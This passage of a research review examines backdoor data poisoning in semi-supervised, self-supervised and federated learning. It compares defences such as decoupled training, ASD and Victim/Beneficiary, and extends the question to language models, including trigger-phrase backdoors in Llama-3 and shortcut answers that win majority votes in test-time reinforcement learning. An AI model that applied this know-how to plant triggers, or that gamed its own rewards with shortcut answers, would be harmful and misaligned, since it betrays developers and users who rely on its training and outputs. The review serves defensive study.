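Suppose the collection contains two photographs with the grid, one of a dog and one of a cat. Both are labelled "cat", so the dog photograph's label is false.

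A model that classifies by content might give the dog photograph a 0.02 probability of "cat". The loss on its false "cat" label is then −ln 0.02 = 3.9, which is high enough for the defence to delete the label, and the model assigns "dog" instead. The false label would have pushed the grid's weight towards "cat" by 0.98, but the photograph now pushes it slightly away from "cat".

If the model gives the cat photograph a 0.95 probability of "cat", the loss is only 0.05 and the label looks trustworthy. Even if the defence deleted the label, the model would assign "cat" again. In both cases, the model still associates the grid with the class.

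So pseudo-labels can break the link only when the original labels are false. This resolves the apparent contradiction, because the gridded cats in the opening example are all like the second photograph. But the model can relabel the dog correctly only if it doesn't already rely on the grid.

### When the model already follows the pattern

In *Towards Understanding How Self-training Tolerates Data Backdoor Poisoning*, Pal, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a network on a fifth of CIFAR-10, after adding a patch and a false label to a tenth of those images. The attack's success rate was 100%. They then dropped the original labels and applied the self-training procedure of Jain and colleagues, which accepts the most confident pseudo-labels first.

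Attack success fell to 0.8% when the unlabelled images contained no patches, but stayed at 100% when a tenth of them carried the patch. It also stayed at 100% when the unlabelled images were clean but the network relabelled the original labelled images as well. A network that relies on the patch classifies a patched dog as the target class, so relabelling gives the image its false label again.

The 0.8% is less impressive than it looks, because the procedure ends by training a new network from scratch. If that step was run here, the new network was never trained on the patch.

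Pal and colleagues then heavily cropped the original images and turned them upside down to try to hide the patch while the network relabelled them. With patches on 1% of the unlabelled images, the attack success rate fell to 2.4% for one patch and 5.0% for another. With patches on 10%, it was still 75.0% and 50.9%, probably because they did not crop the unlabelled images before labelling them. Accuracy fell from about 82% to between 70% and 73%.

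### Three ways to split the data

The main defences try to avoid this problem by getting the new labels from a model that has not learned the pattern.

In *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2022) first train the feature layers without any labels, using SimCLR, a form of contrastive pretraining. They then freeze those layers and train only the final layers on all the original labels. They treat the half of the images with the lowest loss as trusted and train the whole network with MixMatch, updating the split after every epoch.

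When training uses no labels, nothing pushes the model to group a dog image containing the pattern with cats. In plots of the learned features, images with the pattern lay close to other images of their true class, whereas ordinary supervised training put them in a separate cluster. When Huang and colleagues replaced the SimCLR features with features from supervised training and kept the later stages, attack success was between 98% and 100% for all four attacks they tried. Semi-supervised training alone could not remove a link between the pattern and a class that the model had already learned, as in Pal's experiment.

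Gao, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset*, start instead with ten images per class that the developer knows to be clean. Their method, ASD, gradually adds the images with the lowest loss to this trusted set, first from each class and later from the whole collection, until the set contains half the images.

This leaves out clean images that are hard to recognise, because their loss is high too. ASD therefore makes a temporary copy of the model and trains it for one epoch on all the original labels. The loss on a patched dog labelled "cat" might fall from 3.9 to 0.1, because the copy quickly learns the patch, while the loss on an unusual but correctly labelled cat might fall only from 3.9 to 3.5. ASD treats the half of the images whose loss fell least as clean and discards the copy. Without this stage, accuracy was only about 80%.

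Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Victim and The Beneficiary*, use two networks and treat early confidence as a reason for suspicion. They train the Victim on all the images for one epoch and measure the entropy of its predictions,

entropy = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

where pₖ is the probability of class k. Entropy is low when the network is confident. Because networks usually learn a pattern quickly, the method treats low-entropy images as suspect, and from then on it trains the Victim only on those. The Beneficiary, which is the network the developer will use, trains on the remaining images. The method blends the regions that most influence its predictions with parts of other images, which can break up a pattern that the filter missed.

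In the last stage, the Beneficiary labels the suspect images, and the method subtracts the Victim's probabilities from those labels. Suppose the Beneficiary labels the patterned dog "dog", while the Victim follows the pattern and gives "cat" 0.98 and "dog" 0.01. The target becomes 0.99 for "dog" and zero for "cat". If the Beneficiary wrongly labels the image "cat", the target for "cat" is only 0.02, so the image hardly affects training.

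The same subtraction weakens the correct label of the patterned cat to 0.02, so it offers some protection where an ordinary pseudo-label would not, provided the Victim has learned the pattern.

### Results with false labels

The table shows each paper's results for its own method on CIFAR-10, with clean accuracy first and attack success second. Without a defence, accuracy was 94–95% and attack success was at least 95% in all these tests.

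| Pattern | Decoupled training | ASD | Victim and Beneficiary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch, false labels | 92.4% / 1.0% | 93.4% / 1.2% | 94.0% / 0.6% |
| Blended picture, false labels | 92.2% / 1.7% | 93.7% / 1.6% | 94.4% / 0.6% |
| Slight warping, false labels | 91.2% / 0.4% | 93.1% / 1.7% | 94.2% / 0.5% |
| Small patch on altered images, correct labels | 89.7% / 0.0% | 93.1% / 0.9% | 94.2% / 1.0% |

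Patterned images with false labels made up 5% of the collection in the tests by Huang and Gao and 10% in Zhu's, far more than the 0.2% in most of the experiments on unlabelled data.

Decoupled training defended less well when other researchers tested it. Gao and colleagues measured 100% attack success on CIFAR-10 with a pattern that varies from image to image, a type of attack Huang and colleagues had not tried. On a set of 30 ImageNet classes, the blended pattern also succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 0.2% in a similar test by Huang and colleagues. Gao and colleagues attribute these failures to the stage that trains the final layers on all the original labels, because the model can learn the pattern there.

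They also report that decoupled training took almost 13 hours on CIFAR-10, compared with under three for ASD. But they ran the contrastive stage of decoupled training for 1,000 epochs, whereas Huang and colleagues ran it for 100. With 100 epochs, the total would be about five hours.

Seeing what the new labels themselves contribute requires comparing training before and after the semi-supervised step, as Zhu and colleagues did with the Beneficiary. The table shows attack success after training on the filtered images alone, then with ordinary semi-supervised training added, and then with the subtraction applied to the suspect images.

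| Pattern | Filtered images only | Ordinary semi-supervised training | With subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warping, false labels | 25.2% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Varying pattern, false labels | 50.0% | 28.8% | 1.4% |
| Small patch, false labels | 0.4% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| Blended picture, false labels | 1.4% | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| Patch on altered images, correct labels | 2.1% | 3.3% | 1.1% |

Ordinary pseudo-labels helped most with warping, where the filter had missed many patterned images but the network still labelled most of them by content. With correct labels, attack success rose slightly, as expected from the two-image example. I give this rise little weight because it is only 1.2 points, and attack success rose by a similar amount for the small patch with false labels.

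### Why clean-label poisoning often failed

The two-image example implies that these defences should fail against clean-label poisoning, but the last row of the first table shows almost no successful attacks. Other tests in the same papers suggest that the new labels were not the main reason the attacks failed.

Huang and colleagues also tried stopping before the semi-supervised stage. They trained the final layers on the frozen SimCLR features using every original label, so all the patterned cats kept the label "cat". Attack success was still only 5.9%, compared with 99.2% without a defence. The features apparently carried little information about the patch. SimCLR crops, recolours and blurs its training images, which can easily hide a small patch, just as strong augmentation hid the small squares.

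Gao and colleagues found that this attack was fragile even in supervised training. CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, reduced its success rate from 99.9% to 1.1% without deleting any labels. All five attacks with false labels still had success rates above 99% under CutMix. In Zhu's experiments, filtering alone reduced the clean-label attack's success rate from 96.9% to 2.7%.

ASD's protection also depends on its starting set of 100 images. When three of them carried the pattern, the clean-label attack succeeded 1.5% of the time, but with four it succeeded 98.9% of the time. The blended pattern with false labels showed the same jump, while success rates for the small patch and warping stayed below 6%. A developer therefore has to inspect the starting images carefully.

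The strongest support for the two-image example comes from Zhu's tests of decoupled training on correctly labelled images. The table gives attack success.

| Pattern, with correct labels | No defence | Decoupled training | Victim and Beneficiary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, weaker image alteration, CIFAR-10 | 96.9% | 91.1% | 1.0% |
| Patch, stronger image alteration, CIFAR-10 | 94.7% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
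| Waves, no other alteration, CIFAR-10 | 64.8% | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| Waves, no other alteration, 12 ImageNet classes | 89.2% | 98.5% | 0.0% |

The wave pattern is the most similar to the grid because it covers the whole image and leaves the content recognisable. Decoupled training gave no protection against it on the ImageNet classes but did work on CIFAR-10, where the waves were fainter and apparently on a smaller share of the target class. Correct labels alone are therefore not enough to make the defence fail.

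The two rows for the patch also fit the example, because a model mislabels more images when they are strongly altered, as in Connor and Emanuele's experiments.

However, with the weaker alteration, Huang and colleagues measured 0.01% and Zhu and colleagues measured 91.1%. The number of patterned images probably doesn't explain this difference. Huang and colleagues put the patch on 1,250 images, a quarter of the target class. Zhu and colleagues give a rate of 10%, which most likely means 10% of the target class, or 500 images. If they had put the pattern on 10% of the whole collection, no clean image of that class would have remained, and the undefended model could hardly have reached 95% accuracy.

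The target class is a more plausible cause, since Huang used cats and Zhu used airplanes. Cats are harder to recognise, so more of the altered cat images may have lost the target label. ASD worked about equally well for both classes in Gao's tests, but nobody has compared them for decoupled training.

### Later methods

Researchers have continued to change how the data is split. *DLP* (2024) starts semi-supervised training from a very small set of high-confidence labels. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) describes two other successors. Progressive Isolation (2024) tries to reduce the number of clean images wrongly set aside, and Mind Control through Causal Inference (2025) uses a causal model to separate the pattern from the true class.

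*CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) uses CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions, to help find the patterned images. The paper tests the defence against eleven attacks, including three that keep the correct labels. One of those three uses the wave pattern. On CIFAR-10, the defence takes less than three minutes once the developer has trained an initial model on the suspect data.

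*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) develops an idea similar to the Victim network. Its method, HARVEY, briefly trains a model on the whole collection and treats the half of the images with the lowest loss as suspect. It then repeatedly trains a model to follow the injected pattern as strongly as possible and uses that model to improve the split. It needs no images known to be clean.

HARVEY treats low-loss images as probably poisoned, while decoupled training and ASD's early stages treat them as probably clean. The difference depends on whether the model has learned to rely on the pattern or the content. A dog image with the pattern and the label "cat" has a low loss if the model relies on the pattern, but a high loss if it relies on the content. A correctly labelled cat image with the pattern can have a low loss in both cases, so decoupled training may treat it as clean even though HARVEY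 would treat it as probably poisoned.

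## Do the findings hold beyond small image benchmarks?

Most experiments so far have used small networks trained from random parameters on images 32 to 96 pixels wide. A developer today is more likely to start from a large pretrained model and use full-size photographs. No one appears to have published a test of an injected pattern in FixMatch or a similar method under those conditions.

Two earlier results bear on this question but don't answer it. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, a network pretrained on ImageNet learned the pattern less readily, but the test still used CIFAR-10 images. In Zhu's tests on 12 ImageNet classes, a wave pattern succeeded 98.5% of the time after decoupled training, but the model may have learned it from the original labels before it assigned any pseudo-labels. The formula for the push doesn't answer the question either, because a pretrained model should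 recognise the patterned images more easily in both views, which raises both s and p.

The findings also seem not to have been tested directly in text classification or medical image segmentation, and they may not hold in either. Strong augmentation of a sentence usually means rewording it, which might delete a word inserted as the pattern. In segmentation, the model assigns a class to every pixel. A grid over a whole scan would cover both healthy and diseased tissue, so its pseudo-labels would not all belong to one class.

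### Learning a pattern without pseudo-labels

Self-supervised pretraining, such as the SimCLR stage of decoupled training, uses no pseudo-labels, so it helps to show what they contribute. After pretraining, the developer trains a classifier on the network's outputs with labelled images. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2022) tested an attack they call CTRL, which uses a faint pattern that covers the whole image.

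They put the pattern on 1% of the training images, all from one class, and trained a ResNet-18 (a standard mid-sized network) with three self-supervised methods. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100, shrunk to 64 × 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 80.5% / 85.3% | 47.6% / 68.8% | 42.2% / 20.4% |
| BYOL | 82.2% / 61.9% | 50.8% / 42.3% | 45.9% / 37.9% |
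| SimSiam | 82.0% / 74.9% | 52.6% / 83.9% | 40.2% / 39.2% |

So a network can learn to connect a pattern with a class without ever assigning a class to the patterned images. The paper explains this with a simplified model in which the output for a gridded cat is a blend,

(1 − α) × (output for the cat) + α × (output for the grid)

Training increases the agreement between the outputs for two views, measured by multiplying them. When both views blend a cat image with the grid, the product has four parts: cat with cat, grid with grid, and cat with grid twice. If the grid's share of the blend, α, is 0.3, their weights are 0.49, 0.09, 0.21 and 0.21. The two mixed parts pull the grid's output towards the cats' outputs. When the classifier later learns from clean labelled images which outputs correspond to "cat", the output for a ship with the grid can fall among them.

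Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the average agreement between a patterned image from another class and a clean image of the target class:

agreement ≥ α − ε / (2(1 − α))

where ε is a small number. With ε at 0.1, the bound is 0.04 when α is 0.1, 0.40 when α is 0.5 and slightly below zero when α is 0.95. They conclude that a pattern can be too strong, because it then dominates the output and leaves little of the cat to connect it with. A falling lower bound doesn't prove that the agreement itself falls, but their measurements do show a fall. As the pattern grew stronger, the share of target-class images among a patterned image's nearest neighbours rose from zero to 100% and then dropped back to zero. Attack success followed the same course. In supervised training it reached about 100% and stayed there.

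Pseudo-labels may still let a model learn an injected pattern from fewer images than self-supervised training does. On CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, a self-supervised method, attack success was close to 50% when 0.5% of the images carried the pattern and apparently about 24% at 0.1%. FixMatch, which uses pseudo-labels, reached 88.1% with a grid pattern on 0.2% of the images. A possible reason is that a pseudo-label pushes the pattern directly towards one class, whereas self-supervised training only brings outputs closer together. But the two studies used different patterns and networks, and neither compared the two kinds of training on the same images.

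The CTRL abstract claims a success rate of at least 99%, which the paper reaches on CIFAR-10 by making the pattern much stronger on the test images than on the training images. The runs in the table also used a stronger pattern at test time. With equal strengths, the success rate was 36% in one experiment and 67% in another that seems to use the same setting. In the two datasets with 100 classes, 1% of the images is about the size of a whole class, so nearly every training image of the target class may have carried the pattern. Even so, the success rate on ImageNet-100 was low.

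The success rate also varied with the type of network. On CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, it was 79.8%, 54.8% and 38.3% for three smaller networks. The paper describes this as insensitivity to the choice of network, but such a wide range makes that description hard to support.

Li and colleagues pretrained a network on CIFAR-100 with patterned images, then trained a classifier on top of it for CIFAR-10. The classifier labeled 55.7% of ordinary test images correctly but only 20.5% of patterned ones. A developer who downloads a pretrained network could therefore end up with a classifier that is sensitive to the pattern, even if all their own images are clean.

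They also tried several defences. Activation clustering failed to identify the target class even when they supplied the labels it needs. Searching for the smallest change that produces each class failed in every trial; nobody had tried this on the FixMatch models. Random noise of up to 16 levels on the 0-to-255 brightness scale left attack success high, while 25 levels cut it to 16% and lowered accuracy by 2.1 points. This makes UPure's results look even odder, since it stopped the grid attack completely with a typical change of 1.4 levels. But the pattern and training method were different, and UPure concentrates its noise in the fine detail.

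### When participants keep their data

In federated learning, participants such as hospitals keep their images and send a central server only their changes to a shared model. *Poisoning Semi-supervised Federated Learning via Unlabeled Data* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) combined federated learning with FixMatch. The server trains a model on 10,000 labelled images and sends it to 100 participants. Each participant uses the model to label their images, trains it on the confident pseudo-labels and returns the result. The server then combines the results into a new model.

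The attacker controlled up to 30 participants and altered between 0.1% and 1% of the unlabelled images. The table gives attack success for small convolutional networks. Each range runs from the result with 0.1% of images altered to the result with 1% altered.

| How the images were spread | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| All classes everywhere, one participant compromised | 66–75% | 58–70% |
| All classes everywhere, 30 compromised | 84–99% | 75–94% |
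| Two classes per participant | 96–100% | 86–99% |

These figures come from an attack that, like Carlini's, makes the model misclassify particular chosen images, and the paper explicitly excludes injected patterns. Its tables don't give clean accuracy for these runs. The study therefore supports the claim that wrong pseudo-labels can spread through a federated system, but there seems to be no experiment on whether a model trained in such a system can learn to treat a pattern as a sign of a class. *HPE* (2026) studies injected patterns in federated training, but with self-supervised learning, which doesn't use pseudo-labels.

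Liu and colleagues found MixMatch slightly more resistant than FixMatch in most cases and attributed this to MixMatch's strong augmentation and cross-entropy loss. Those are features of FixMatch, not MixMatch, and the differences were never more than four points, so I would not draw any conclusions from that comparison.

In federated training, the server never sees the images, so it can't check them for injected patterns. The proposed defence keeps only participants whose changes to the model resemble the server's own. In one CIFAR-10 setting, it reduced the attack success rate to 12%. It might do worse against an injected pattern, because a participant who trains on correctly labelled cat images with a grid added would send mostly ordinary changes.

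### Language models that train on their own answers

Some language models now learn from questions without known answers. In test-time reinforcement learning, the model answers each question many times, and the most common answer becomes the pseudo-label. Answers that match the pseudo-label get a reward of 1, the others get 0, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. The vote takes the place of FixMatch's confidence threshold, but in its basic form it doesn't reject any questions.

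In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) trained five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters in this way on problems from a mathematics competition, taking 64 answers per question. All five improved, and the best went from 24.0% to 37.7%.

Confirmation bias occurs here as well. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, the vote will usually reward the wrong one, which then wins more easily next time. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this loop and finds that wrong majorities become much more common as questions get harder. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also reports that voting often induces confirmation bias, and gives more weight to answers whose reasoning steps the model was confident about. *Detecting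 and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that such remedies treat bad pseudo-labels as a fixed problem, when the labels can get worse during training.

Chance also affects which answer wins the vote. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that when the model's answers to a question are scattered, another round of sampling may change the winner.

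Filtering can keep the labels accurate. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision*, He, Liu and Sanchez (2026) accept a model's answer only when repeated attempts mostly agree. On four sets of problems, between 91% and 100% of the accepted answers were correct. But they used these answers only as worked examples in later prompts, not as training data, so the study can't show what a model would learn from such labels.

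Khattar and colleagues come closer to the question about patterns because they changed the unlabelled questions. For every 100 mathematics problems, they added 60 requests that a model ought to refuse. In all 15 combinations of model and added requests, accuracy on mathematics ended 1.5 to 14 points lower than after training on the mathematics alone. Some models resorted to stock phrases. One often called a problem a classic and answered 0, whether or not that was right. This looks like a shortcut, because the model produces an answer that wins the vote without solving the problem.

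They conclude that the training amplifies whatever the model already tends to do with the added requests, but one of their own results contradicts this. The smallest model complied with 74% of the requests in one set before training and with none afterwards. Their account of the vote suggests why, since the method compares only the ends of the answers, and refusals tend to end alike. If 47 of 64 answers comply but all end differently, while the other 17 refuse in the same words, the refusal wins the vote. The training therefore favours the most uniform response, which may not be the most common behaviour.

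None of the added requests contained a fixed pattern associated with one answer. The experiment shows that some unlabelled inputs can change how a model handles others, but not that a language model learns an injected pattern through its own pseudo-labels.

### Does a learned pattern survive in generated text?

Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested a related case in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model on data with 2% of the examples altered to make it give a certain response, such as a refusal, when a request contained a trigger phrase. They had the model answer ordinary questions and checked its answers, which could serve as training data for a second model.

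The first model usually learned the trigger, with success above 84% in 13 of 15 combinations of attack and response. Yet the unwanted response never appeared in more than 0.45% of the generated answers. Liang and colleagues attribute this to how rarely the questions involve the relevant topics or triggers. A model that refuses only when a question contains a certain phrase will answer other questions normally. Among about 4.3 million questions in public training sets, at most 0.24% were related to the topics or triggers they examined.

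This is the reverse of what happens with images. In FixMatch, the unlabelled images already contain the grid, and the model only has to supply the label. In Liang's experiment, the unlabelled questions are clean, so they rarely trigger what the model has learned. If the questions contained the phrase, the two cases would be much more alike.

Liang and colleagues argue that the attacker can't control the questions, so even a much larger share of altered examples in the first model's data would not help. That may be too strong, because the questions in their scenario come from public datasets and real users, and an outsider can contribute to both.

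Content that does not depend on a trigger can spread. When Liang and colleagues added such content to otherwise ordinary training answers, it appeared in 22% to 67% of the generated answers in the same 15 combinations. They report that a second model trained on such text was affected about as much as the first. This is a different problem from a shortcut triggered by a pattern, because the model has learned to produce the content in general.

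Training on clean-looking text can also pass on an unwanted preference. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) instructed one model to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase unrelated sentences. Training a second model on the paraphrases raised its preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points. The preference increased even when the sentences expressed dislike of the animal. Researchers dispute how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes this kind of transfer to LoRA, a technique that trains small added components instead of the whole model. The preference in the paraphrasing experiment also came from another model, whereas a model that trains on its own answers has no separate teacher.

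### From the laboratory to the web

All these results come from laboratory experiments in which researchers altered their own copies of datasets and tested models they had trained themselves. None of the studies documents a deployed classifier that learned an injected pattern, or anyone harmed as a result.

To do the same to a real developer, outsiders would need, among other things, access to the data, which these experiments assume. Li and colleagues call the assumption practical because self-supervised learning often uses huge unlabelled collections from public sources, but they did not try to place altered images in such a collection. Shejwalkar and colleagues also added the patterned images directly to the training set, as did Connor and Emanuele. Liu's strongest results assume that the attacker already controls 30 of 100 participants.

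A real attempt would have to meet conditions that the experiments assume. For altered pictures to make up 0.2% of a million web images, the developer would have to download 2,000 of them, all of a single class. Resizing or compression might then damage a fine grid before training. But the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none exist, since a model that had learned a pattern would still do well on ordinary images.
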